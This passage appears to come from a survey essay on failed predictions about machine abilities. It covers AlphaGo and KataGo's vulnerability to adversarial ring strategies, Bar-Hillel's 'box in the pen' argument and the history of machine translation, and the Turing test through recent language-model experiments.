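*Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is the probability that the policy network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves that the policy network favours, but the bonus *u* shrinks as it tries them, so a move must produce good results to keep its place. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it scores the position with

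*V* = (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*,

where *v* is the value network's estimate and *z* is the result of one quick game played out with the crude policy. Giving the two equal weight (λ = 0.5) worked best. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

The policy network that imitated people worked better in this search than the copy that had improved through self-play, although the copy was the stronger player by itself. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

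AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a head start. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine (*Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*) that he had not expected this for another five to ten years. AlphaGo's next opponent was Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. According to the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence*, Jaeho Yang of the Korean Baduk (Go) Association thought the computer might win a game or two but doubted it could win the match.

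AlphaGo won the match in March 2016. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut wrote afterwards in an email quoted in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

Fotland's remark about brute force has proved more accurate than Hut's forecast. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the result against Fan Hui, similarly says that methods searching over all possible sequences of moves "don't have a chance in Go".

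### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so a critic could say that its intuition came from people. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program began with random play and was given only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to produce move probabilities and estimate who will win, and it no longer plays games out to the end during search. In training, it plays itself, searching before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then guides a better search, and the process repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version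 that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

The next program, AlphaZero, used almost the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learning each game separately. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program of the older type. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

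These programs look at far fewer positions than Deep Blue did.

| Program | Game | Positions a second | Source of its judgement of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | 126 million on average in longer searches | Patterns chosen by people |
| Stockfish (2016 champion version) | Chess | 70 million | Features chosen and tuned by people |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess | 80,000 | Network trained by self-play |
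| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | About 4,000 | Network trained by self-play |

(The last figure comes from AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds during training.)

Programs that use neural networks examine fewer positions than older programs did, but running a network on one position takes several orders of magnitude more computation than applying an older program's scoring rule. Their total computation therefore does not fall in proportion to the number of positions. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

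### Did the networks do the work of intuition?

Critics said that Go needs intuition. One interpretation of AlphaGo is that they were wrong about the game, because people use intuition to cope with Go but a machine can manage without it. Another is that Go does need intuition but the critics were wrong about machines, because AlphaGo's networks do for it what intuition does for a person.

In principle Go doesn't need intuition, because an unlimited computer could search every line to the end. The interesting question is whether a machine that someone could build needs anything like intuition. If it doesn't, a plain search with more computing should be able to make up for the loss of the networks, and a network that can't look ahead should play badly. If the networks function as intuition, a network should play well without looking ahead, and a search without one should be much weaker.

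The results favour the second view. AlphaGo's improved policy network, with no search at all, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The network of the final AlphaGo Zero, also without search, had a rating of 3,055. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 with its full search. (On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.)

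AlphaGo Zero needed search to reach the top level of play. Search raised its rating to 5,185, over 2,000 points above that of the network alone. With a gap that large, the version with search would almost never lose to the network alone.

Dreyfus held that a chess player first zeroes in on a promising part of the position and then counts out, working through possible moves one by one. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero fit this account surprisingly well, although Dreyfus had thought that digital computers could not zero in. AlphaGo's policy network picks out promising moves from the whole board without working through a list of facts, and its search then counts out. AlphaGo Zero's network even learned to zero in from counting out, because it was trained largely to copy the conclusions of earlier searches. This does not show whether human intuition develops in a similar way.

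The network's judgement differs from a person's, even though it does the same job. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on human games, and that network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences but later favoured variations that nobody had known. It learned only late in training about "ladders", long chases across the board that human beginners meet early. A later section covers the human chess concepts that researchers have found inside AlphaZero.

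In the article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed to another difference. People recognise patterns in faces, language and much else, often after a few examples, whereas AlphaGo needed millions of examples and recognised only patterns on Go boards. It could not even transfer what it had learned to a similar game with different rules. AlphaZero only partly overcame this limitation, because it used one method for three games but needed a separate network, trained from scratch, for each.

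The journalist who interviewed Hut in 1997 wrote that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. Like Hofstadter with chess, he had expected that a machine able to win at one game would be able to do much else.

### Weak strategies that beat strong programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2023, made mistakes that a beginner would avoid, which suggests that a network's judgement cannot replace a strong player's in every position.

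KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

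The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers estimate makes the program much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware.

The attacking program wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. It is otherwise a weak player that human amateurs can beat. During most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

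One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free moves, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved versions and also tried two defences of their own. One alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced the usual type of network, which gradually combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly.

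| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (KataGo of December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences stopped the attacks they were built against, and most of them made a new attack harder to find or less reliable. The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions would do.

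Comparisons with human play need care, because the adversary could practise indefinitely against KataGo, which never learned from its losses. No human player has ever been in that position. A professional who was also unable to learn might have weaknesses too, but that would not explain why the ring works against KataGo and not against ordinary amateurs.

Hut and others had forecast when a machine would beat the best people at Go, and machines now do, so the attacks do not undo AlphaGo's victory. But they show that the networks are brittle, meaning that they fail on cases that a person with the same skill would handle easily. The networks seem to substitute for a strong player's judgement in the positions that normal play produces, but much less reliably in other positions. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring. KataGo had practised on many examples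 of it and still lost to rings of a slightly different shape.

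## Translation, and the claim that it needs knowledge of the world

A program can play chess or Go without knowing anything beyond the board. Translation is harder to do without knowledge of the world, because people write for readers who already know a great deal. Dreyfus listed translation among the activities he called "totally intractable" for digital computers, but the best-known argument against machine translation came from someone who had spent years working on it.

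Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951. He believed that in June 1952 he was the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers, and he had visited almost all the major American groups. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he advised researchers to stop aiming for translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality. By "high quality" he meant as good as the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

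### The box in the pen

His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out what "pen" means here. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Other languages almost certainly have different words for the two, so a translator must choose.
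2. Anyone who knows English well chooses the enclosure at once.
3. They can do so because they know roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.
4. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain this knowledge, and the sentence is grammatical with either meaning.
5. So a machine that has only a dictionary and a grammar can't choose correctly, except by a rule made up for this sentence, which would fail on the next one.

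This is a mechanism-based argument in which the missing mechanism is knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel considered two ways around it.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation, suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning if it looked at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, for whom people write books and articles, and that Weaver had simply assumed it was true of computers as well. He also showed how neighbouring words can mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

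Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested first that the machine be given the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts. For example, someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

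Bar-Hillel's example of the chairs is a weak reason to give up on the encyclopedia. He said that people infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and he granted that a machine might do the same. His better point was that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make the right inference in the right circumstances. Macklovitch (1995) likewise observed that a machine would need to reason about sizes as well as know them. But the lack of a proposal in 1960 is not evidence that no "imaginable" program could do this.

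Bar-Hillel was also willing to assume that sentences of this kind are rare, and that whole scientific articles might contain none. But he thought a translation service would need a human editor as long as such sentences sometimes came up. This doesn't fit well with his own standard of quality. If average translators make mistakes, a machine that occasionally mistranslates "pen" could still match them by making fewer mistakes elsewhere.

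Bar-Hillel argued that the remaining problems were harder than they looked. Suppose a program settles the meaning of 16 words in a 20-word sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. The number of possible versions falls from tens of thousands to 3^4, or 81, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and he expected that a few percent of it could never be done.

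### What he ruled out

It is unclear how long Bar-Hillel thought his argument would hold, because he wrote in the appendix that fully automatic, high-quality translation won't come "in the foreseeable future", but in the main text that the argument comes close to proving it unattainable "altogether". In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. A physicist who reads "slow neutrons and protons" usually knows whether the protons are slow too, but Bar-Hillel thought a computer could have no counterpart to that knowledge.

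Yet Bar-Hillel had repeatedly mentioned a possible exception. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he said that fully automatic, highly accurate translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or a combination of the two. In the 1960 survey he wrote that machines that could not learn "in a sophisticated sense" would never consistently translate well, which leaves open what learning machines might do. By 1962 he considered it premature at best to speculate about using learning machines for translation.

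His 1953 guess has proved much more accurate than what he later felt certain of. A neural network with 200 billion 16-bit weights takes up 3.2 trillion bits. Large language models are about that size or larger, and they also learn.

In the 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel also argued that his colleagues overrated statistics. Some groups distrusted published grammars and dictionaries and wanted to derive the rules again from a large collection of texts. He called this wasteful because existing grammars already rested on far more text than any of these groups could collect, and nobody had shown that starting from nothing would be faster or more reliable than correcting them. The objection was reasonable because people were analysing the texts and writing the rules, but it is weaker against a program that does the analysis itself.

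Bar-Hillel also warned against printing the most frequent translation of an ambiguous word. The result might read smoothly and be about 95% correct, but readers could not tell which 5% was wrong. He called such output low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise" and preferred a clumsy text that showed the editor where the translation was uncertain.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964, American government agencies that had paid for research on machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. *The Present State of Machine Translation* (National Academies), a chapter of the committee's 1966 report, concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It cited a test in which readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21% more slowly and scored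 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations. The committee thought a breakthrough very unlikely but did not claim to have proved it impossible. In *ALPAC* (1996), Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian. He says the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation research for about twenty years.

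The report's samples contain real cases of Bar-Hillel's problem. One program, translating an article about space biology, listed seeds of "wheat, peas, onion/bow", because the Russian word for "onion" also means "bow", the weapon. Another wrote "cages of different fabrics" where the correct translation was "cells of different tissues". A reader who knows what biologists study would avoid both mistakes.

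Bar-Hillel's question came up again around 1971, when the US Air Force paid for a study by Lehmann and Stachowitz of the University of Texas. Bar-Hillel spoke at one of its conferences about what improvements to expect in quality, speed and cost. In *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Lehmann and Stachowitz recommended more research, arguing that "quality translations can be achieved in the near future". They expected progress to come mainly from linguistics, but the next big advance used hardly any, and quality translation took much longer than they thought.

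### Learning from paired sentences

By law, the Canadian parliament publishes its debates in English and French. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) describes how a team at IBM extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences from these records. The team used some of the pairs to build a translation program, without giving it a dictionary or a grammar.

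To translate a French sentence *T*, the program looks for the English sentence *S* that a translator most probably started from. It chooses the *S* with the highest value of

Pr(*S*) × Pr(*T* | *S*).

Pr(*S*) is the probability that someone would write *S* in English. The program estimates it from how often each word follows the one before it. Pr(*T* | *S*) is the probability that a translator would turn *S* into *T*, and the program calculates it from the probabilities that particular English words produce particular French words.

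The difficulty is that the paired sentences don't show which word goes with which. A small invented example shows how a program can find out. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At the start, each English word is equally likely to produce any of the three French words. The program then repeats two steps:

1. It divides the credit for each French word among the English words in the paired sentence, in proportion to the current probabilities.
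2. It recalculates each English word's probabilities from the credit that word has received.

In the first round, every French word's credit splits evenly. "The" gets half the credit for "la" in both pairs, which makes 1, and half each for "maison" and "fleur". Its new probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "House" gets half the credit for "la" and half for "maison", so its probabilities are 0.5 each. "The" is now a less likely source of "maison" than "house" is, so "house" gets more of the credit for "maison" in the next round.

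| Round | "the" produces "la" | "the" produces "maison" | "house" produces "maison" | "house" produces "la" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of the correct pairings approach 1. IBM's program did the same thing on a much larger scale, and learned how many French words an English word tends to produce and where in the sentence they go. In one experiment it started by treating 9,000 French words as equally likely translations of each of 9,000 English words. From 40,000 pairs of sentences it learned that "the" produces "le" with probability 0.610 and "la" with probability 0.178.

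The program also learned that "hear" produces "bravo" with probability 0.992, because English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" to show approval and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" It recorded this custom only as a number attached to a pair of words, with no indication that the number was peculiar to parliament.

In a second experiment the team limited the program to 1,000 common English words and had it translate 73 new French sentences. They judged 48% of the results to be reasonable translations and 37% to be ungrammatical. Correcting the output took about 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch. But these were easy sentences, and the program still fell far short of Bar-Hillel's standard.

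A program of this kind has no good way to translate "pen" in Bar-Hillel's story. It uses the same word probabilities in every sentence, and its model of word order takes into account only the previous word, so it can't connect "pen" with "box" four words earlier. It would tend to choose the more common translation, as Bar-Hillel had feared.

Brown and colleagues recalled that researchers had abandoned Weaver's statistical ideas after raising "numerous theoretical objections", but thought the real obstacles had been slow computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. Papert had made a similar reply to Dreyfus about chess, and in both cases the critics had mistaken the limits of small machines for limits of the method.

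### Neural translation and attention

Around 2014, researchers began replacing these tables of probabilities with neural networks. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training on paired sentences. Early versions encoded the whole source sentence as a single list before translating it, which lost a lot of the detail in long sentences.

Attention solved this problem by letting the network look back at the source. Before writing each word of the translation, the network does three things:

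1. It scores every word of the source sentence for how useful that word is at this point.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the words' lists of numbers, using those weights.

To translate "pen", for instance, a network might give a weight of 0.6 to "pen", 0.25 to "box" and the rest to the other words. Transformers, which most translation systems and language models now use, also apply attention among the source words themselves, so the list of numbers for "pen" can change when "box" is in the sentence. A transformer also takes word order into account, so it can treat "the inkstand was in the pen" differently from "the pen was in the inkstand".

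Attention lets "box" affect the translation of "pen", but it doesn't supply the fact that boxes are bigger than writing pens. Nobody programs that fact in, so the network has to learn something equivalent from its training text, and a collection of paired sentences may contain few examples that would help.

### Tests on ambiguous sentences

Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a good test of a language model, because people have discussed it for over sixty years and the model's training data probably includes the answer. A fair test needs new sentences that pose the same problem.

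*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of common sense in translation from Chinese to English. Language experts wrote ambiguous Chinese sentences that a reader can resolve with common sense, and professional translators gave each one a correct and an incorrect translation. For example, one Chinese word means "attack" in a sentence about the enemy's building and "research" in a sentence about a technical problem. Guessing would get half of the 1,200 items right.

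Neural translation systems did little better than that. Their accuracy was at most 60.1%, and their consistency across contrasting sentences was at most 31%. Some researchers said the quality of such systems was approaching that of professional translators.

He and colleagues also tested early language models trained on large amounts of text but not on translation. They gave each model only the two English versions and recorded which one it assigned the higher probability. The test could work without the source sentence because in 1,124 of the 1,200 items the wrong version is odd in itself, as in "The leg that repairs the table." The best model, BERT-large, chose correctly 71.2% of the time. It got 81.8% right when the difficulty lay in the meaning of one word, as with "pen", and 62.3% when the answer depended on more of the context.

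The two results aren't directly comparable, because the language models never had to process the Chinese text. But they suggest that a program can learn something about tables and legs from text alone, and that translation systems of the time had learned too little about them. Liu, Wang and colleagues later confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that translation systems handle such cases better when they start from a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

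General language models now translate too, and they read far more text than any collection of paired translations contains. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test in which a model must choose between translations of a word according to the context. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, was right 94% of the time on the final test set and 86% on the set used for trying out prompts. This was a different test from that of He and colleagues, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure progress exactly. It still makes it very hard to maintain that computers have no counterpart to the reader's background knowledge. (A related kind of test, which Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed, uses pronouns that a translator must match to the right noun.)

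Bar-Hillel therefore seems to have been right that translation needs knowledge of the world. Systems with little of it made the mistakes he predicted, and they improved as they gained more. But he was wrong to think that a machine could get this knowledge only if people compiled it into an encyclopedia. A later section covers how far a language model's knowledge resembles a person's.

### How good machine translation is

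In 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news translated into English. Other researchers soon disputed this, and part of the disagreement was about whether people should judge single sentences or whole documents. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of how systems use the surrounding text, cites one reply, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity in Neural Machine Translation*.

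Judging translations one sentence at a time can hide the mistakes that Bar-Hillel was worried about. He and colleagues give a Chinese phrase that can mean either "members of two parties" or "two members of the party". If the text goes on to say that they are attacking each other's parties, the second translation is wrong. If it says that they are running for party chairman, the first is wrong. Someone who sees only the ambiguous phrase has no reason to mark down either version.

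Language models have since overtaken the systems in that dispute. The 2024 findings of WMT, the main annual comparison of translation systems, have the subtitle "The LLM [large language model] era is here but MT [machine translation] is not solved yet" (cited in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they still mistranslate some sentences.

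In 1960 Bar-Hillel offered to find Russian sentences that any proposed program would turn into gibberish or, worse, into something meaningful but wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) does much the same for current models. Its contributors collect texts, images, audio and videos that strong systems translate badly, and invite others to add more. In one example, every model tested wrongly read an ambiguous Yoruba phrase as a question. In another, three people sign the Chinese word for "home" near writing that says "Peking University". No model gave anything like "home", and two answered "Peking University".

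People chose the examples in such a collection because machines had failed on them, so it can't show how often machines make mistakes. Human translators would probably fail on some of them too. The models it names include GPT 5.4 Mini, which is not OpenAI's strongest, so better models may already get some of the examples right. The collection shows that machines can still make mistakes that a competent translator would avoid, although Bar-Hillel's standard allowed for some mistakes.

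Literary translation requires more than the kind of translation Bar-Hillel had in mind, and he said he was not qualified to discuss it. IBM's team said they were not aiming for it either. They mentioned that Proust's seven-volume novel begins and ends with the same word, and that some English translators have tried to keep this. A program that translates one sentence at a time could not detect the repetition.

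Sometimes a translator should also keep an ambiguity. *Last Translation Benchmark* includes a famous Latin sentence, addressed to someone going to war, in which "never" can belong to the words before or after it. It can mean "you will return, never will you die in war" or "you will return never, you will die in war". Most of the models gave a fluent German version of the hopeful reading, and a reader who knew no Latin would have no reason to suspect another.

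## Open conversation and the Turing test

In conversation, a machine has to come up with its own reply to whatever is said next, whereas in translation it only has to restate what someone else has said. Long before computers existed, people argued that only a thinking being could hold a conversation.

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people and asked how anyone could tell the difference. He allowed that a machine might utter words, or cry out when someone touched it in a certain place. But he could not conceive of one that arranged its words to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He reasoned that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation. He thought it practically impossible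 for a machine to have enough parts for all the situations in life.

Descartes therefore gave a reason why every other method must fail, which most mechanism-based arguments don't do. His premise was reasonable in an age of clockwork. A computer doesn't need a new part for each task, because one machine can run any program, but a critic could still object that nobody can write a rule for every possible remark.

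In a 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. A machine could write any number of good sonnets without meeting this condition, so Jefferson was not predicting what machines would write.

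### Turing's test and forecast

Alan Turing, who worked at the same university, answered Jefferson in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which.

Turing replied that if the only proof of thought is to feel oneself thinking, then nobody can know that other people think either. We normally assume that they do, and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. He imagined an interrogator questioning a machine about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the interrogator suggests "a winter's day", the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to that. Turing doubted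 that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

Turing also discussed the objection that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance. He answered that people may still obey laws of behaviour that nobody has written down. He also suggested building a machine that learns as a child does instead of programming an adult mind.

Turing saw that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the imitation game. He called this a strong objection, but said it need not trouble us if a machine won. The game could therefore provide evidence that a machine is intelligent, but very little evidence that it isn't.

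Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. But in a BBC discussion in 1952, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. He also said that the judges should not be experts on machines.

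### Critics who expected machines to fail

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that only a being that had experienced the world as we have could pass a rigorous version of the test. He thought passing would prove intelligence, but that the test was too closely tied to human life to be a useful measure of intelligence in general. He compared it to a test for flight used by islanders who have only seen seagulls fly. They say that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull, which would rule out a helicopter.

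French's questions test for associations that people pick up without noticing. An interrogator might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a glamorous film star, or how well a purse would serve as a weapon. The interrogator puts the same questions to a sample of people beforehand and checks which candidate's answers are closer to theirs. French argues that a machine lacks these associations because it has not lived a human life, which assumes that they have no other source.

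Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith gave a mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which appeared in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It runs roughly like this:

1. A conversation is a complex system, in which the speakers keep changing the subject, their purposes and even what their words mean.
2. Nobody can model such a system accurately, and past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones.
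3. Computers can only run mathematical models, including those they learn from samples.
4. So no computer can master open conversation.

The second step may well be true if "accurately" means predicting where a conversation will go. But a speaker only needs a suitable reply to what the other person has just said, and there are usually many. Similarly, forecasters can predict whether it will rain tomorrow even though the weather is also a complex system.

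### Critics who granted the performance

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued against what he called strong AI. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020) explains this as the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

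John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rulebook specifies. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

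The main reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that if anything in his head understood Chinese, he would too, which his opponents deny. They can reply that his brain would be running two systems, and that he can report on only one of them.

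Searle's example also relies on our picturing a man with some cards and a book. A language model with 200 billion weights needs roughly 400 billion arithmetical steps to produce one piece of a word. Searle would need more than 12,000 years to do this by hand at one step a second. Our confidence that nothing in the room understands may depend on how small and simple we imagine the room to be, although his argument doesn't depend on speed.

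According to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), people often take Searle's argument, which grants the machine perfect answers, to predict nothing. Bishop shares Searle's conclusion and tries to use it to explain the mistakes that AI systems make, saying that computation "cannot understand anything at all". Searle's room does not support this explanation, since it understands nothing and makes no mistakes.

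Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that looks up its replies instead of computing them. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a fixed length, say an hour. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, however well it talked.

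Block's machine, which looks up whole conversations, is close to the one Descartes had thought impossible in practice, with a separate part for every occasion. If a conversation is 100 words long and there are ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10^100 conversations to store, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle to show that intelligence is not the same as behaving intelligently. But since nobody could build it, a real machine that converses well must use a more compact method. A later section discusses whether that amounts to understanding, along with the claim that words need a connection to the world.

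### ELIZA and the contests

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) showed that a very simple program could impress people. Its best-known version imitates a psychotherapist. It searches for a keyword in what someone types and rearranges the sentence around it, so that "I am unhappy with my job" might produce "How long have you been unhappy with your job?" If it finds no keyword, it replies with something like "Please go on." People nevertheless attributed understanding to it, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect.

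The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges, ran from 1990 to 2020. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that no program was ever declared to have passed. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling a third of its judges. It had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers took their pass mark of 30% from Turing's forecast, though it isn't clear that he meant it as a pass mark.

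### The experiments with language models

In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen had each interrogator talk to a single witness, either a person or a machine, for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. This version of the test is easier for the machine than Turing's because the interrogator never compares a person and a machine side by side. In earlier experiments that allowed this comparison, interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

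Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe experiments with the harder, three-party version of the test, which they first reported in 2025. The participants were 126 psychology students at one university and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. The median game had eight messages.

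The researchers gave some models minimal instructions. They told these models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the rules and some recent news. Other models received the same instructions but were also told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen this persona after trying out five prompts and seven models.

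| Machine | Instructions | Judged human by students | Judged human by Prolific workers | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 254 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 247 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 141 |
| ELIZA | Written rules | 18% | 27% | 133 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 125 |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's low scores show that they were not simply guessing.

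The persona doubled GPT-4.5's overall score, from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen point out that every program needs some instructions, and that without them a language model would reveal that it was one. But the minimal instructions already gave GPT-4.5 its goal, and it couldn't work out how to achieve it on its own. As with Deep Blue, some of the insight came from the people who prepared the machine.

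These results easily meet Turing's forecast, since interrogators playing against GPT-4.5 with the persona were right only 27% of the time. He was wrong about the date by more than twenty years, and probably also about how much storage the machine would need. At 16 bits per weight, LLaMA-3.1-405B takes up about 6,500 times what he thought sufficient.

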